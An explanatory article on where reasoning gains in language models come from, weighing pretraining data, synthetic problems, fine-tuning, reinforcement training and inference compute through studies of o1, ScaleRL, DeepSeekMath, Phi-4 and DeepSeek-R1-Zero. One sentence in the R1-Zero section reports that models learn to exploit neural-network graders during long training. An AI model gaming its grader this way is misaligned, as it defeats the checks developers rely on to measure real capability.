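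For o1 itself, the best public evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's announcement. They plot OpenAI's measurements of o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and the other against compute used while answering, both on logarithmic scales. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered a factor of about 100. OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers on these axes, which confirmed his estimate.

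Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grows by a factor of 100, or 30 points for each factor of ten. Over the same range of reinforcement compute it rises only from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten. Ord treats the second slope as half the first. If $R$ is reinforcement compute and $T$ is inference compute, then in the middle of the range

$$\text{score} \approx \text{constant} + 15\log_{10}R + 30\log_{10}T.$$

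Multiplying $T$ by $k$ therefore raises the score as much as multiplying $R$ by $k^2$. For example, ten times more reinforcement raises the score as much as about three times more inference, and matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement.

The rounding matters somewhat. At 16.5 points for each factor of ten, climbing 60 points would take about 4,300 times more reinforcement compute, not 10,000. OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed a longer curve, on another version of AIME, rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement compute grows by a factor of 10,000. That slope gives a figure of about 7,400. All three estimates are far above 100, so the general pattern does not depend on exactly how one reads the charts.

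Ord also checked the rule against later models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement training as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. This second check is weak because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement compute and could only say that a tenfold increase over o3 would fit the rule. Neither comparison holds the base model fixed, so better pretraining may explain part of the reduction in tokens.

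The training chart is still the closest thing outsiders have to a direct measurement of reinforcement in o1. The score doubled, from 33% to 66%, during what seems to be a single training process. There are two reasons not to use that curve to explain the whole gain from GPT-4o to o1. First, OpenAI did not say whether answers got longer during training, and if they did, some of the 33 points also required more inference compute. Second, the curves begin well above GPT-4o's score. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that the first version of o1 in the o3 chart already scored around 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. GPT-4o scored 9% to 12% on AIME 2024. The two exams may differ in difficulty, but an early stage that the charts do not cover probably contributed too. It could have been fine-tuning on written reasoning, a better base model, or the first and most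 productive steps of reinforcement.

### How steep a reinforcement curve can be

Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agreed that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement training. It also agreed that reinforcement training makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it doubted the figure of 10,000, because Ord had estimated slopes from a small number of points on charts whose axes had no numbers. The labelled version of the charts supplies the missing numbers, but the small number of points remains a problem.

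Epoch AI's more important objection was that the slope depends on the training method. Reinforcement was a small part of the total cost at the time of o1, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient, and methods have probably improved since. As evidence, Epoch AI cited the largest public study of the question, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to compare reinforcement methods. Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each.

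They describe the results with the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate after an amount $C$ of reinforcement compute, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. The success rate is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$ when $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper.

Many choices of method mainly changed the steepness. Changing the training-loss formula, for example, raised $B$ from 1.77 to 2.01 with little effect on the ceiling. Other choices moved the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Doing the final calculation at higher precision reduced that mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set of runs. The team combined the best choices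 into a recipe named ScaleRL. In its longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

According to Epoch AI, ScaleRL's success rate rises more than twice as steeply with the logarithm of compute as that of GRPO, DeepSeek's method. The slope at the midpoint of the curve is proportional to $B(A-R_0)$, so a higher ceiling $A$ makes the rise steeper even if $B$ stays the same. If OpenAI had also doubled its slope, then by Ord's formula 100 times more reinforcement training compute would have improved performance as much as 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI cautions that the ScaleRL study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the comparison is only an illustration.

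The slope can vary greatly. In a standard ScaleRL run, the fitted value of $B$ is 1.92, and going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about 4 times more compute. In Ord's reading of o1, the same gain takes 10,000 times more, which would require a $B$ of about 0.3. Part of the difference must come from the setting, since Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on problems from one set and tested on other problems from that set. o1's training was probably much more varied, and AIME is a separate exam. Ord's slope therefore describes OpenAI's training in 2024 and early 2025, and there is no reason to assume it holds for reinforcement learning in general.

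A steep curve also flattens sooner. A standard ScaleRL run has made about 99% of its possible gain by the time it has used ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, so more compute of the same kind adds almost nothing. This finding is closer to Ord's view than to Epoch AI's. To go further, the developer has to change something else, such as the problems, the permitted answer length or the base model. Increasing the answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the estimated ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645.

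Changing the base model had a larger effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement compute. A developer who switched to Scout would get a better result from the same reinforcement recipe, and the improvement would be due to pretraining. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, notes that the study gives no guidance on which base model to choose or on how different training problems would change the curves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) identifies the same gap in scaling research generally. Pretraining studies take the later use of the model as given, and reinforcement studies take the starting model as given, so neither measures how pretraining changes the reinforcement curve.

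Such curves also do not justify very long forecasts. Khatri and colleagues mostly predicted the second half of a run from the first, an extrapolation by a factor of two. They also fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the first half of their longest run. It predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the S-shaped curve and the straight line on a logarithmic axis as approximations that hold over a limited stretch of training. In its experiments, how well either one predicted later results depended on the mixture of training problems and on the test.

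### Falling costs

Epoch AI also replied to Ord that the cost of longer reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

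Some of this comes from cheaper hardware and faster software, which have no effect on what a model can do. Some comes from training, because developers have taught models to reason more concisely and train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. A solution that once required a long search can become training text for the next model, which then needs fewer tokens to find it. Under Ord's accounting, the gain would count as inference compute in the first model and as training in the second, although the first model's search was the source of both.

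Epoch AI concedes that the benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained by imitation tend to do better on tests than in other work. Falling prices also do not affect Ord's point, which concerns the most capable models at release, when users have to run them at their original cost.

### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

Ord based a forecast on these slopes. Developers had been able to scale up reinforcement training with little extra compute because they started from such a small amount. If reinforcement uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, ten times more reinforcement multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal compute for the two stages in July 2025.

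The earlier models used little compute for reinforcement training, but the amount is uncertain even for DeepSeek, which published more than most. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement training used about 20% as much compute as its pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1.

In the original version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, dated 20 October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from ten times more reinforcement training, and then the end of cheap scaling. The November revision allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. Epoch AI had made a similar argument earlier in 2025, before GPT-5. It expected that the compute used for reinforcement training might catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year, and that its growth would then slow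 from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. But it added that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case improvement could continue after compute growth slowed.

Ord's longer-range claim is much less secure. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord estimates that matching one such step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore 1,000,000 times more reinforcement training compute, which no developer could afford. A separate argument, that reinforcement training supplies far less information per unit of compute than next-token prediction, supports the same conclusion. The conversion from pretraining to inference relies on two earlier studies, one of them about board games. The conversion from inference to reinforcement training squares the factor of 1,000, based on the slope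 from o1 and o3. Epoch AI considers it possible that the slope is twice as steep, which would reduce the factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000.

Models improved a great deal after Ord's forecast, both on GPQA Diamond and in writing Olympiad proofs. Ord had left room for one or two more jumps from reinforcement training and for continued gains from inference, so the forecast did not imply that progress would stop in 2026. The higher scores are not enough to tell whether developers used up the remaining reinforcement gains that required little compute, found methods that gain more from each increase in compute, improved pretraining or let the models think for longer.

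Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, shows why it is hard to separate the gains from pretraining and reinforcement. Meta reports that success on the model's training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of reinforcement steps, both for single attempts and for the best of 16. But Meta also reports that its new pretraining method matched the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Comparing the two finished models' scores would therefore combine the effects of both changes. Separating them would require testing versions of the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement, at equal answer lengths. Meta's curves show only how one model changed during training.

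## DeepSeekMath: changing the pretraining text and the problem sets

Some developers have published enough about their training data for outsiders to see the effect of changing it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM trained further on mathematical text. The largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 33.6% of MATH problems, while no model in the original 2021 tests had solved more than 6.9%.

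In February 2024, DeepSeek beat that score with a model 77 times smaller. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 36.2% for a base model with 7 billion parameters. That model trained on 500 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code, while the largest Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens of technical text. The quality of DeepSeekMath's training text may also have been better.

### Finding mathematics on the web

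Most of the mathematical text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team trained a small classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web pages, and 500,000 other pages from the archive. They used it to score about 40 billion pages and kept the highest-scoring ones, which totaled 40 billion tokens.

A classifier like this mostly finds pages that resemble its examples. To widen its range, the team looked for websites where the classifier had picked out more than 10% of the pages, such as the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. They hand-labeled the parts of those sites that contain mathematics, added the pages the classifier had missed to its examples, and trained it again. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They stopped because they had already collected nearly 98% of this text by the end of the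 third round. They also removed passages that shared a run of ten words with a test problem, though such filters miss most reworded copies.

### Equal training on different text

To compare this collection with earlier ones, Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each collection for 150 billion tokens. The table shows the results in percent and roughly how many times each copy went through its text. GSM8K is the set of school word problems described earlier.

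| Training text | Size (billion tokens) | Passes through the text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | – | – | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 3 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 | 1.2 | 23.8 | 13.6 |

The choice of text clearly matters, since training on 150 billion tokens of MathPile barely improved the model's scores on these tests. But the copies trained on the same number of tokens from collections of very different sizes, so DeepSeek's collection could have produced better results just by being larger. The team's learning curves partly address this. After 50 billion tokens, about one pass through Proof-Pile-2, the copy trained on DeepSeek's text was already ahead of the one trained on Proof-Pile-2. Neither copy had repeated much text by then, so the difference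 probably came from quality. DeepSeek's larger collection then let its copy keep improving after the others had levelled off.

Over 85% of MathPile consists of research papers from arXiv, which many developers had included in their mathematical training text. Shao and colleagues tested such papers alone and found no benefit. A 7-billion-parameter coding model that scored 12.5% on MATH fell to 11.5% after training on MathPile and to 11.1% after training on a larger set of arXiv papers. This may be because research papers often leave out the routine steps that school problems test. ArXiv papers might still help when mixed with other text or used to train a larger model, and DeepSeek did include them as 10% of the final model's training text.

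DeepSeekMath also tested the common belief that learning to program helps a model reason. A 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, then 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Starting with code gave 15.3% on MATH and 21.9% on GSM8K, compared with 14.4% and 19.1% for general text. The MATH difference is hardly larger than the sampling error. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage gave 12.1% on MATH, slightly worse than mathematics alone (13.1%). Code helped much more when the model could solve problems by writing Python programs, with mixed training giving 13.5% on MATH and mathematics alone 6.5%.

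### Scores after each stage

DeepSeekMath began as a coding model that scored 12.5% on MATH. Further pretraining on the 500 billion tokens raised this to 36.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 problems with worked solutions raised it to 46.8%, and reinforcement training with GRPO, which the paper introduced, raised it to 51.7%. Of the 39-point gain, about 24 points came with the new pretraining text, 11 with fine-tuning and 5 with reinforcement. The small open model had nearly caught up with GPT-4, which scored 52.9% at the time, and most of its gain came through imitation.

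These shares depend on the order of the stages, and this reinforcement training was much more limited than o1's. It used about 144,000 questions from the fine-tuning data, all related to GSM8K and MATH. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, whereas o1 averaged about 5,000 per question on GPQA Diamond. The model therefore could not learn the long chains of thought that later accounted for so much of the gain in reasoning models. The five points are what reinforcement added to short solutions.

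Shao and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem before and after reinforcement training to see what had changed. Accuracy by majority vote went up, but pass@k did not. They concluded that reinforcement had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without improving its fundamental capabilities. They thought their method might be partly responsible, because they had reused the fine-tuning questions and sampled answers in the simplest way. Later researchers repeated the test with many more attempts per problem.

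### How developers make synthetic problems

The web has a limited number of good problems with correct solutions, so developers use models to write more. Alibaba and Microsoft used similar methods for Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4, both from late 2024.

They start from existing problems or documents. For example, one problem in the MATH training set asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, which is 7. A model could write a variant in which the sum runs to 20 and the answer is 2. The developer then has a model write several solutions to each problem. If the correct answer is known, as it is for the original problem, a program keeps only the solutions that reach it. A new variant has no answer key, so the developer usually takes the most common answer as correct. This works well unless most of the solutions contain the same mistake, in which case the developer trains the model on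 that mistake.

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several rounds of this process. In each round, the best model so far wrote new solutions, and a second network that scores solutions helped choose among them. The final fine-tuning set had 2 million examples in English and 500,000 in Chinese. The Qwen team also used models to produce pretraining text, by extracting questions and answers from documents and by inventing new ones. They removed training problems that were too similar to test problems. The remainder problem above was removed because the MATH test contains the same question with 9 in place of 8.

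*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data. For some, a model turned a chain of reasoning in a book or scientific paper into a question and answer. For others, a model criticised and rewrote its own first attempt. The team dropped questions as too easy if all sampled answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. They suggest that model-written solutions are easier to learn from than human-written ones. A person may work out the final answer elsewhere and put it at the top of the solution, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before it sees any of the reasoning.

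Fine-tuning a model on only its own correct solutions is hard to classify as either imitation or reinforcement. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reinforcement gradient given earlier comes entirely from the correct solutions, so fine-tuning on them pushes the model in much the same direction. Reinforcement training also samples new solutions as the model changes and, in GRPO, penalizes wrong ones. When Shao and colleagues compared these methods on a small model, fine-tuning on newly sampled solutions eventually beat fine-tuning on solutions sampled once at the start, and GRPO did better still. Some of the gain that developers attribute to better data may therefore come from the answer checks used to select it.

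### Measuring the effect of synthetic text

Scores for the Qwen team's models rose a great deal before any reasoning model could have supplied the training text. The table gives the base models' MATH scores in percent.

| Base model | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (general) | 21.7 | 44.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2-Math | 44.4 | 50.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 49.8 | 55.4 | 66.8 |

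After fine-tuning and reinforcement training, the largest Qwen2.5-Math model solved 9 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (30%) in a single attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 1. GPT-4o scored 9% to 12%, and o1 scored 74%.

These results do not isolate the contribution of synthetic text. Between Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, the mathematical corpus grew from 700 billion to over 1 trillion tokens. The additions included web pages, books and code as well as synthetic problems, and the team also started from a better general model. Reinforcement also contributed indirectly, because the model that generated the new synthetic text, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, had been trained with GRPO.

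Abdin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for Phi-4, training models on different mixtures of text for 1 trillion tokens each. They kept a quarter of the text the same and varied the rest. When they divided the rest equally among synthetic text, web text and model-written versions of web pages, the model scored 5.4 points lower on MATH than with the mixture they finally chose. When the rest was all synthetic, it scored 4.0 points higher. With the same amount of training, the all-synthetic version therefore scored 9.4 points higher on MATH than the equal split, but it scored 6.3 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, so the final mixture included more web text. The advantage of the most synthetic mixtures over the final one largely disappeared after fine-tuning and preference training, which suggests that later stages can sometimes make up for differences in pretraining.

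Questions written by people worked substantially better than synthetic ones, even though models wrote many of the solutions. Much of the benefit may come from pairing a good human question with a clear machine solution.

GPT-4o was Phi-4's teacher, but the finished Phi-4 scored higher on MATH (80.4% to 74.6%) and GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%). Abdin and colleagues see this as evidence that their methods go beyond copying a teacher. Phi-4 was already ahead on MATH after supervised fine-tuning, with 77.1%. It had only 47.3% on GPQA at that point, and overtook GPT-4o after further training on pairs of better and worse responses. The team built some of these pairs by checking which continuations led to correct answers. Contamination is unlikely to explain the mathematics result, because Phi-4 also beat much larger models on the November 2024 AMC, a US school competition held after the team had finished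 collecting data.

### Which documents help with reasoning

Higher scores don't reveal whether a model has learned methods from its pretraining text or remembers particular calculations. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Removing one document and repeating the whole of pretraining would show that document's effect, but it would cost far too much. The team instead estimated the effect with influence functions:

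$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta).$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, $\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ is the training loss on document $x$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A positive score means that giving the document slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

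The team scored how much each of 5 million documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematics covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the answer appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although the 5 million documents contained the answers to many of the individual steps.

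Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems, whatever the numbers. Many of them explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or a short program. The models seem to have learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. Code was more common among the influential documents than in the training text as a whole, which fits DeepSeek's results, but this was also true of the documents that made answers less likely. arXiv papers were another important source, although DeepSeek had found that training on them alone did not help. Both findings can be true, because a paper can make the wording of a solution more likely without making the model more accurate.

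This is evidence about where basic mathematical ability comes from, but it is much weaker evidence about AIME problems, which are far harder than any of the questions in the study. Ruis and colleagues sampled 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text, and ignored the fine-tuning data. Rare documents outside the sample could have mattered more, although they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

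### Adding reasoning examples early or late

If pretraining teaches procedures, worked examples of reasoning might be more useful there than in fine-tuning. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) by training 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. They pretrained one model only on general text, which included mathematics and code. For others, questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the text. The team then fine-tuned the models on reasoning examples and gave two of them reinforcement training with GRPO.

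The table compares the general-text model with the model whose pretraining included the widest range of reasoning examples. Scores are percentages, and the first four rows are averages of two tests.

| Tests | Stage | General text only | With reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | After pretraining | 47.2 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | After reinforcement | 77.9 | 90.1 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | After pretraining | 47.1 | 54.5 |
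| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | After reinforcement | 38.9 | 64.9 |
| AIME 2024 | After reinforcement | 12.3 | 45.2 |
| AIME 2025 | After reinforcement | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | After reinforcement | 28.2 | 31.7 |

Both models had the same fine-tuning examples and reinforcement method, so the large gaps on AIME come from pretraining. Anyone who saw only the second model's final scores might have credited them to reinforcement. The AIME 2024 gap may be somewhat inflated, because the reasoning examples could have included problems from that exam or close copies. We can learn little from GPQA here, since both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

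Akter and colleagues conclude that the advantage of early reasoning examples grows with each later training stage. Their overall averages show this, but they cover different tests at different stages. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the gap between the early-reasoning model and the general-text model shrank from 25 points to 12, partly because the early-reasoning model had little room left to improve. On the knowledge tests, the gap grew from 7 points to 26 because the general-text model lost 8 points while the early-reasoning model gained 10. The general-text model may have lost points because fine-tuning suited it badly or because the test format changed.

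The team also asked whether more fine-tuning could make up for the lack of reasoning examples in pretraining. Doubling the fine-tuning raised the general-text model's average from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained with such examples. In mathematics and science, however, those two models scored almost the same, and only the models with more varied examples were far ahead. This test also does not separate timing from quantity. The models with early examples were trained on about 200 billion tokens of them before fine-tuning began, probably much more than the doubled fine-tuning supplied. A fairer test would give the general-text model the same 200 billion tokens after pretraining.

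*Physics of Language Models* (2026) draws on controlled experiments in which fine-tuning added missing retrieval and reasoning skills only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. This suggests that part of NVIDIA's result came from the amount of practice. The paper still recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining early, because a short period of later training won't replace them.

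In NVIDIA's fine-tuning, the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Doubling a large set of mixed examples lowered one model's average mathematics score from 28.4% to 23.5%. Fine-tuning the same model only on examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens raised the score to 61.0%. Longer examples may contain better reasoning, but they also teach the model to write longer answers, so some of this gain probably depends on extra inference compute.

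The best proportion of reasoning examples also probably differs between models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a very small model on an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations. The model saw every fact individually, but only some facts appeared in multi-step reasoning examples. The team then tested it on reasoning chains that required the other facts. A mixture of single facts and reasoning examples worked better than either alone. As the chains got longer, the best mixture generally contained more single facts, because each reasoning example used more of the training budget and left less for learning the facts.

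## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement applied straight to a base model

DeepSeekMath's small gain from reinforcement came on top of supervised fine-tuning. Eleven months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement alone, without supervised fine-tuning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

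### The training run

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Because a base model only continues text, the team placed each question in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers. The template fixed the order of the two parts and the markers around them, but included no advice on how to reason.

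The reasoning questions were about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for following the required format. Guo and colleagues avoided neural-network graders because they had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

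At each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated the parameters using those 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, it generated about 5.3 million answers. The maximum answer length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, compared with 1,024 for DeepSeekMath.

R1-Zero's reinforcement training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the whole training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours and about $5.5 million, so the reinforcement training cost about 3.6% as much. The R1-Zero figure excludes the team's earlier experiments on smaller models.

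### What changed between the base model and R1-Zero

The table compares R1-Zero with its base model and with the finished DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base with supervised fine-tuning and a more conventional reinforcement stage. CNMO is China's national high-school mathematics olympiad. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts. All scores are percentages from Guo and colleagues.

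| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 | – | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH-500 | – | 90.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 |

The 62-point rise on AIME somewhat overstates how much the model improved at mathematics. A base model can fail because it drifts off topic or never states an answer, and almost any later training fixes those problems. V3 scored 39.2% without being a long-thinking reasoning model. The 39-point gap between V3 and R1-Zero is a more cautious estimate of what this kind of reinforcement adds, although V3's own later training may also have taught it some mathematics.

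Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap. DeepSeek used the same kind of ten-word filter as it did for DeepSeekMath, and that filter misses paraphrases. But R1-Zero led V3 by 45 points on the 2024 CNMO, which was held after the base model's training text ended in July 2024. The math problems used for reinforcement came from competitions before 2023.

The general-knowledge scores hardly moved, as we would expect from training that supplies questions and checks answers but provides no explanatory text. The ten-point rise on SimpleQA is more surprising. R1-Zero may have become better at recalling facts it already had, or the base model may have been bad at giving short answers. On GPQA, part of R1-Zero's lead may come from practice, since it had trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions.

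### Why this is the strongest single case for reinforcement

DeepSeek has released the parameters of both R1-Zero and the base model it started from. Better pretraining can't explain the gain, because it is measured from that same base model. With o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outsiders had to guess which base model the developer had started from and what else had changed. During R1-Zero's reinforcement training, the model received questions, a template and a grade on each of its own attempts, but no worked solutions.

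Some of R1-Zero's gain depended on letting the model generate longer answers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reinforcement from that of inference compute. Guo and colleagues report that answers grew steadily longer during training, and that length and accuracy both jumped when they doubled the token limit at step 8,200.

But extra tokens help a model without this training much less. The team gave 366 problems from 2024 competitions to GPT-4o and to R1, the model DeepSeek developed from R1-Zero. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793. Sampling GPT-4o 16 times and taking the majority answer used more tokens than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. In a long chain of thought, a model can return to an earlier mistake, which it can't do across separate attempts. So, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain from longer answers comes partly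 from the training.

### How the released R1 differs

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore brought back supervised fine-tuning for R1, the public model.

The team collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples produced an intermediate model, Dev1. Reinforcement, with an added reward for staying in one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2. The team used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the whole set to make Dev3. A second round of reinforcement, partly on human preferences, produced R1.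 AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses on general requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base + reinforcement | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base + a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 + reinforcement | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
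| Dev3 | Base + 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 + reinforcement | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The extra stages made R1 much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero, but it was hardly better at mathematics and did worse on CNMO and GPQA. R1's reinforcement stages and data preparation took another 46,000 GPU-hours.

Dev3 is the most useful model for comparing imitation with reinforcement, because it matched R1-Zero on AIME from the same base model by next-token prediction alone. Even Dev1's few thousand examples raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%. But Dev1 and Dev3 both copied reasoning from models that reinforcement had already improved, so their scores are not evidence that reinforcement is unnecessary. DeepSeek also used Dev3's 800,000 examples to train its smaller distilled models.

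### The "aha moment"

Guo and colleagues also present part of an answer from the middle of R1-Zero's training as a sign that reinforcement leads a model to develop reflection and checking without anyone demonstrating them. In the excerpt, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. After several lines of algebra, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

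DeepSeek's researchers support the claim by counting occurrences of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether self-reflection was new. They ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's template and looked for self-reflection with a list of telling phrases and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They found it already present in the base model, which wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in an answer about Pascal's triangle and "Aha!" in another answer.

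So the base model already showed some reflection before reinforcement, though Liu and colleagues found it more often in R1-Zero. How much more often is unclear. They measured R1-Zero's answers at about eight times the length of the base model's. If answers grew by a similar factor on the questions DeepSeek used, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words would mean that these words had become no more frequent per line of text. DeepSeek's list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long argument. The surge in "wait" may be better evidence of increased reflection, but it happened around the time the token limit was doubled.

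It is also unclear how much the reflection helps. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero for each question that had prompted some self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may be more likely to recheck its work when an attempt is going badly. Reflection could correct some of those attempts and still appear in answers with below-average accuracy.

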